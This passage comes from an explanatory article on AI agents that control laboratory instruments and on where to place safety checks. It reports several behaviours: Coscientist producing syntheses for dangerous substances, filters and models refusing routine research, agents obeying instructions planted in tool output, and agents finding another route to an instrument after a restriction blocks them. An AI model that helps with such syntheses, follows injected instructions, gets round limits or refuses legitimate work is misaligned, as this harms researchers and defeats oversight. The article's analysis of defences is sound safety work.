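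Some processes also have to stop at the right time. At the University of Washington, Zihao Song used an agent to watch a machine that copies DNA in repeated cycles of heating and cooling. The agent follows the rising signal and stops the machine at the right moment, because extra cycles cannot be undone. Each cycle is slow enough for a model to keep up, but a script or the instrument itself has to stop faster processes.

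### Working an instrument through its screen

Many instruments have no programming interface and can only be operated with a mouse and keyboard through the manufacturer's software. Anthropic says MHS doesn't yet work with these instruments and that the company is working with manufacturers to add drivers. According to noze, however, the plate reader at Carnegie Mellon had only an on-screen interface, so its driver presumably worked through that interface.

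Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) make this the main approach in *Owl·AuraID 1.0*. Their agent looks at the screen, moves the mouse and types, as a human operator would. They found that current models were often unreliable with scientific software they had not seen before, and that adding the manual to the prompt did not solve the problem. A procedure may take dozens of actions, and a few difficult steps cause most of the failures. A manual was enough for Coscientist, but it only had to look up commands for a program, not navigate menus.

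Owl-AuraID learns from demonstrations. An expert carries out the procedure once while the system records mouse and keyboard input and changes on the screen. The system then turns the recording into a "skill", a reusable procedure with settings, checks and branches. For example, a skill for an electron microscope lets the user choose the voltage and magnification but keeps the same steps for focusing, scanning and exporting the image. A skill can also include an expert's habits, such as collecting data for longer when the preview looks noisy.

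Deng and colleagues argue that the screen is more than a substitute for a missing interface, because experts make many decisions by looking at live images and spectra. They accept that commands may be more reliable and efficient when the software is open and stable. A command to set 15 kilovolts either reaches the instrument or returns an error, whereas an agent that works through the screen can type 15 into the wrong box. A software update that moves a button could also break a skill. Checks after each step can catch some of these errors, but only if the screen shows what the instrument is doing.

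According to the abstract, the system covers ten categories of instrument, but the section on operating them describes only five, including electron microscopes and X-ray scanners. For some of the others, such as nuclear magnetic resonance, the system seems only to analyse the data, which is much easier than operating the instrument because a bad analysis does not damage the sample.

### Recipes, molecules and a particle accelerator

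Google has worked on more specialised links between models and equipment. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (August 2026) describes a model that wrote growth recipes, and the code to run them, for a vapour-deposition furnace, which grows thin layers of material from hot gases. Checking the recipe is useful because a person or a program can compare its temperatures and gas flows with known limits before the furnace heats up. After that, a mistake wastes a whole run, and a badly grown layer usually has to be thrown away.

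Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*, from October 2026, describes agents that design molecules and use laboratory robots to test them, with the results guiding the next designs. The agents found proteins that bind to cancer targets with "single-digit nanomolar" strength. The usual measure of this is the dissociation constant *K*, and the share of the target that is bound is

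*c* / (*c* + *K*)

where *c* is the concentration of unbound protein. If *K* is 5 nanomolar, a concentration of 5 nanomolar occupies half the target and 45 nanomolar occupies 90%. This is strong binding, though a molecule needs many other properties to become a drug. The measurement also gives the agent a check that doesn't depend on its own reasoning, provided that the test itself is sound.

The Advanced Light Source in California, a particle accelerator that produces X-rays for experiments, may be the largest machine an agent has controlled. Hellert and colleagues describe its agent, the Accelerator Assistant, in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (2025). The control system has more than 230,000 process variables, each a named reading or setting. Given one request in plain English, the agent finds the relevant variables, retrieves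 past data, writes and runs scripts, and analyses the results. The review *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026) calls the Accelerator Assistant the first accelerator control system driven by a language model.

Finding the right variable is a larger and riskier version of the search problem in ToolUniverse. An agent that reads the wrong variable gets a misleading number, but one that writes to the wrong variable may change the beam for everyone using the machine. A range check would miss this mistake if the value were within that variable's limits. A program could instead compare the names in a script with a list of settings the experiment is allowed to change.

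Hellert and colleagues report that the agent prepared a multistage experiment about 100 times faster than experts who wrote the scripts by hand, while following the same safety constraints as human operators. At that rate, a working day of preparation would take about five minutes. The experiment itself is no faster, because the magnets and the beam still take as long as they did before. Operators could use some of the time saved to read the script before it runs.

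## Safety: where to place the checks on a tool-using agent

When an agent prepares experiments as fast as the one at the Advanced Light Source, people have less time to notice a problem, so more of the checks have to be in place before the agent starts. Which checks are useful depends on the kind of harm. Misuse happens when a person asks for something harmful and the agent helps. An accident happens when a person or a machine acts on wrong output. An agent can also take an action nobody asked for.

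Designers can put a check in the model, by training it to refuse some requests, or in the agent's program, which can run a lookup that the model cannot skip. They can also build the check into a tool, an instrument or a supplier's ordering system, or have a person approve important steps.

| Where the check is | Misuse | Accident | Action nobody asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | can consider the purpose of a request, but unreliably | may notice a hazard, or may have caused it | weak, because the model chose the action |
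| Agent's program | stops every listed substance | catches mistakes that someone wrote a rule for | limits which tools the model can call |
| Tool, instrument or supplier | screens an order whichever agent sent it | rejects values outside set limits | refuses commands beyond the agent's permissions |
| Person | works if someone other than the user approves | works if the person can see the hazard | works if the agent asks first |

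ChemCrow requires the user's permission before it starts a synthesis robot. This can prevent accidents but not misuse, because the person who gives permission is the one who made the request.

### ChemCrow's automatic check

Bran and colleagues also built a mandatory check into ChemCrow. When a user asks how to make a molecule, or asks the robot to make it, the software compares the molecule with lists of chemical weapons and their precursors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and the Australia Group, an association of governments that coordinates export controls. If the molecule is on a list, the agent stops immediately. The software runs the check automatically, so GPT-4 cannot skip it.

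If the molecule is not on a list, the software calculates how closely it resembles each listed molecule, and warns the user if the highest score is above 0.35. The score is the Tanimoto similarity, which compares small fragments of the two structures:

*T* = *c* / (*a* + *b* − *c*)

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of distinct fragments in each molecule, and *c* is the number they share. Two molecules with 20 and 25 fragments that share 12 would score 12/33, or 0.36, just enough for a warning. Structural similarity is only a rough guide to danger, since a harmless molecule can share many fragments with a listed one, and a small change in a molecule's structure can greatly change its toxicity. This is presumably why a high score produces a warning and not a stop.

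A list covers only substances that someone has already identified. These lists contain chemicals used in weapons, so they offer no protection against dangerous microbes and omit most of the solvents that cause laboratory fires. Some listed precursors have ordinary industrial uses, but the lookup does not account for the user's purpose, so it also stops chemists who have a lawful reason to make them.

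A second automatic check looks up whether the molecule has an official "explosive" rating in PubChem, a public database. A molecule that nobody has made yet will have no rating. For other hazards, a ChemCrow tool uses a language model to summarise PubChem's safety data. GPT-4 is allowed to fill gaps in the data if the summary states that it did, so some of the safety advice comes from the model's memory.

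Bran and colleagues did not think more extensive safeguards were essential at the time, because ChemCrow posed much the same risks as the separate tools it combines. They added that new tools could change this.

### What refusals block

Coscientist depended more on the model's own judgement. In their 2023 preprint, its developers, Boiko and colleagues, reported asking it to make 11 controlled or dangerous substances. For four of them, it produced a synthesis and began looking up how to carry it out. It refused the other seven, five of them only after searching the web for information about the substance. These tests show that GPT-4 was an unreliable barrier in 2023, but they don't establish whether the four procedures would have worked. The developers withheld code and prompts, which they plan to release only after the United States has developed regulations for AI in science.

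Companies that provide models have since added filters, which are separate programs that can block a request before the model responds. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well filters and models together distinguish dangerous work from ordinary research. It tested 16 combinations of model and agent software on 61 routine tasks based on published studies and 46 invented tasks whose hazard becomes clear only when the agent analyses the data. One routine task, which resembles work on antivenoms, was to design peptides that bind to a cobra toxin.

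The systems refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones, and nearly all refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the filters. GPT-5.5's filter, for example, blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model refused only 4%. Systems that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones (a correlation of 0.91), which suggests that the filters reacted mainly to vocabulary.

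The test's design partly explains this result, because the routine tasks were full of words such as "pathogen" and the team wrote the hazardous ones to avoid obvious warning terms. Wintermute and colleagues also do not consider the routine tasks entirely safe. A provider might choose to refuse them, although this would be a stricter standard than scientific journals apply.

The team then asked the agents to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% before. But in one setup, GPT-5.5 itself also refused 20% of the legitimate, routine tasks. These figures are preliminary because the filters blocked many requests before the models could judge them.

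*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) found that models refused harmless requests much less often. It tested 52 models on 398 questions that they should refuse when asked by the general public and 144 that they should answer. The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the dangerous questions. Most answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused the largest share of dangerous ones, answered only 76.3%. The harmless questions it refused were mostly on topics close to dangerous ones.

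The two tests probably disagree because their requests differ. BioTIER's harmless questions are mostly short and conceptual, and the model answers in one message without tools. BioSecBench-Refusal asks an agent to carry out an analysis, often with data files and specialist terms, and a refusal at any step can end the task. A biologist who asks a question about viruses will probably get an answer, but a filter may stop an agent analysing viral data.

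Refusal rates also change without any action by the user. Marshall and colleagues tested four models in May 2026 and again on 2 July. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous questions rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, and encouragingly, it still answered almost all the harmless ones. Refusals of dangerous questions fell from 67.2% to 52.3% for GPT-5.5 and from 80.2% to 68.0% for Grok 4.20, and stayed at about 95% for Claude Opus 4.8. If a laboratory relies on a provider's filter, its safeguard can therefore weaken within weeks.

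### How much help models give

Whether a refusal prevents harm depends on how much the answer would have helped. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) notes that earlier studies of this question were extremely small, with perhaps eight to ten participants. In a much larger study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory on tasks that model the production of a virus. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes into cells.

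Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The largest difference on a single task was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

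The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn novices into competent virologists, but too few people in either group finished to rule out a moderate effect. If the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have missed it about 64% of the time. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62).

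The models in the trial had no safety filters, so the small effect was not due to blocked answers. But the participants had only chatbots, without specialist biology tools or robots, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Many participants also made limited use of what they had, and 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis.

Agents do much better when the work is on a computer. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) tested agents in *ABC-Bench* on three biology tasks, including writing code for a liquid-handling robot. Every agent outscored the median expert on all three. The agents did worse on a task that required new reasoning than on those with well-documented methods.

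In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents can operate specialist protein-design models. They split a dual-use design project into a planning task and eight practical steps, and did not publish the sensitive details. Seven of the 15 models refused everything. Only Gemini 3 Pro got at least one perfect score in ten attempts at each practical step.

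That does not mean it could complete the project reliably. It succeeded every time on four steps, but only 30%, 30%, 50% and 60% of the time on the rest. If the steps are independent, its chance of getting all eight right in a single run is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.027,

or about one in 37. Even this assumes a prepared computer and correct answers from earlier steps, both of which the test supplied. On the other hand, a person working with the agent could repeat a failed step.

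Cai and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to 11 human experts. The experts averaged 0.55 out of 1 for planning, against 0.88 for Gemini 3 Pro, but they had only an hour. They did better than Gemini at running the design tool (0.86 against 0.76) and worse at choosing the most promising results (0.70 against 0.92). Nobody made any of the proteins, so the scores do not show whether the designs would work. Because of the seven refusals, the test also does not show what those models could do.

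These findings are consistent if manual work is now a larger obstacle for novices than design. Laboratories that customers operate over the internet do much of that manual work, so the trial's reassuring result may not apply to an agent connected to one. The operators of these laboratories and the companies that make DNA to order are well placed to screen requests, because they see what someone wants to produce regardless of which model planned it.

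### Safeguards before autonomy, and the cost to research

In *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy*, Tang, Jin and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should put safeguards ahead of giving scientific agents more independence. They propose regulating the people involved, aligning the agent with human intentions, and using feedback from the agent's environment to regulate its behaviour. The survey by Ren and colleagues describes a more cautious proposal, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it.

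Putting safeguards first makes the most sense for agents that control equipment or place orders. These agents can act on a bad plan immediately, whereas a person has a chance to catch a chatbot's bad advice before following it. Safeguards are also easier to test while an agent still needs a person for the dangerous steps.

The main objection is that broad blocking obstructs legitimate research, and the 2026 tests support this. A system that refuses 74% of routine tasks is little use to a microbiologist, and research on vaccines and antivenoms often involves the same vocabulary as dangerous work. The novice trial also weakens the case for broad blocks on ordinary chatbots, since even unfiltered models gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory. The trial is weaker evidence about current agents, which are more capable and have more tools.

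Marshall and colleagues propose a compromise with three levels of access. Models would answer ordinary biology questions for everyone, but questions about dual-use methods only for verified researchers. They would refuse a small set of questions related to catastrophic harm, except from biosecurity specialists who have passed a stricter check. Cai and colleagues likewise suggest tying access to verified research credentials, and Wintermute and colleagues argue that a public assistant and a platform for verified scientists should have different thresholds.

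With vetted access, the provider knows who is asking, which is information a filter lacks. But vetting confirms a person's identity, not the purpose of each request, and someone else could use a stolen account. It could also exclude capable researchers at institutions the provider does not recognise. An agent working under a scientist's credentials gains the scientist's access, so the provider would still need to monitor what the agent does with it.

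The scheme also cannot cover models that anyone can download, because their developers do not control who runs them. In BioTIER, none of these models refused more than 47.1% of the dangerous questions. Checks by DNA suppliers and laboratories still apply to people who use these models.

### Accidents and missed hazards

Most laboratory accidents involve no bad intent, so vetting users does not prevent them. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on laboratory safety. On written multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o scored up to 86.55%. But when models had to list the hazards in a realistic scenario, the best score was 67.85%. In one scenario, students heated flammable solvents in open containers. GPT-4o warned repeatedly about fire but left out burns from the hot containers and the health effects of breathing the vapour.

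GPT-4o-mini scored highest on the hazard test, apparently because it wrote longer lists. When every model had to name the same number of hazards, the larger GPT-4o did better. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it drafted many of the questions, which experts then checked. All these models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones would probably score higher.

Connecting GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to ChemCrow, a set of chemistry tools, made no significant difference overall and slightly lowered their multiple-choice scores. Giving models retrieved safety documents often made them perform worse, perhaps because general advice distracted them from the details of the scenario.

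Users may not notice when a model's list of hazards is incomplete. In a survey of graduate researchers at the University of Notre Dame, more than 10% regularly used language models to design experiments, and more than 30% rated their trust in the suggestions at 3 or more out of 5. For known hazards, a fixed checklist is a better safeguard than a model's list because it contains the same items every time. Someone trained in the procedure still has to consider hazards specific to the experiment.

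### Checking tool calls

In *SafeScientist*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built an agent with checks at several stages. One monitor screens the user's request, another follows the discussion among the agents that develop the idea, a third examines tool calls, and a reviewer checks the final paper for ethical problems. The team also created SciSafetyBench, a benchmark of 240 risky research tasks and 120 tasks that involve 30 simulated laboratory tools.

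On 20 biology tasks, adding a monitor that screens requests raised the average safety score from 3.30 to 4.83 out of 5. But the agent refused 18 of the 20 tasks, and each refusal automatically scored 5. The two remaining tasks must have averaged about 3.3, the same as the average without the monitor, so the whole improvement came from refusals. Half of the full benchmark's tasks involve no harmful intent, so the agent probably refused some work that a laboratory could have done safely with precautions.

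The monitor raised the share of safe tool calls from 43.3% to 50.0% with an ordinary user, and from 5.8% to 47.5% when another agent gave deliberately dangerous instructions. Even with the monitor, about half of the calls were unsafe in both cases.

A program scored these calls with fixed rules about which inputs are dangerous for each tool. If the tools had enforced those rules, they would have rejected every call the program counted as unsafe. Instrument drivers with safety limits and typed tools that reject invalid calls work this way. A monitor that uses judgement is more useful for dangers that nobody has written a rule for.

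A series of tool calls can be dangerous even when each call is harmless on its own. *SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extends SafeScientist with a verifier that considers each new call along with all the earlier ones. If the combination looks dangerous, the verifier can block the call or suggest a safer alternative. The agent also carries warnings from one stage to the next, so it still has any concerns about the original idea when it plans the experiment.

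SciTrace caught 78.8% of the dangerous sequences that SafeScientist's monitor had missed. With GPT-4o, it raised the share of safe tool calls from 81.2% to 94.7%. The 81.2% baseline is much higher than Zhu and colleagues reported for the same system, so only the comparison within the newer paper is reliable. In a test on another model, the verifier accounted for most of the gain in safe calls, and carrying warnings forward added little by itself.

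The verifier uses the same language model as the agent, so it is not an independent check. Because the benchmark contains only risky tasks, it cannot measure how often the verifier would interrupt ordinary research.

### Actions nobody asked for

An agent can also do something that neither the user nor the designer intended. One cause is misleading text in a tool's output, such as instructions in a web page or file. The model reads these in the same stream of text as the user's request, so it may follow them. Zhu and colleagues list this among the known risks of agents. Software can label tool output as data, but the model may still follow instructions in it, so the agent should have permission to use only the tools and accounts its task requires.

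Restrictions can also fail without any misleading text, because a model that gets an error message may try another way to finish its task. In a laboratory, limiting one tool gives little protection if the agent can reach the same instrument by another route, such as by running code, so the limit has to apply to the instrument itself. When an instrument rejects a command for safety reasons, the agent's program can also pause the run and alert a person, so that the model does not decide what to try next.

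It is more practical to require a person's approval for steps that are hard to undo, such as ordering a material, using up a scarce sample or starting a synthesis, than for every call. Approving every call would be slow, and people tend to stop reading requests that are nearly always harmless. A person who sees only one call at a time can miss a dangerous sequence, as SafeScientist's monitor did, so the request should show what the agent has already done and what it plans to do next.
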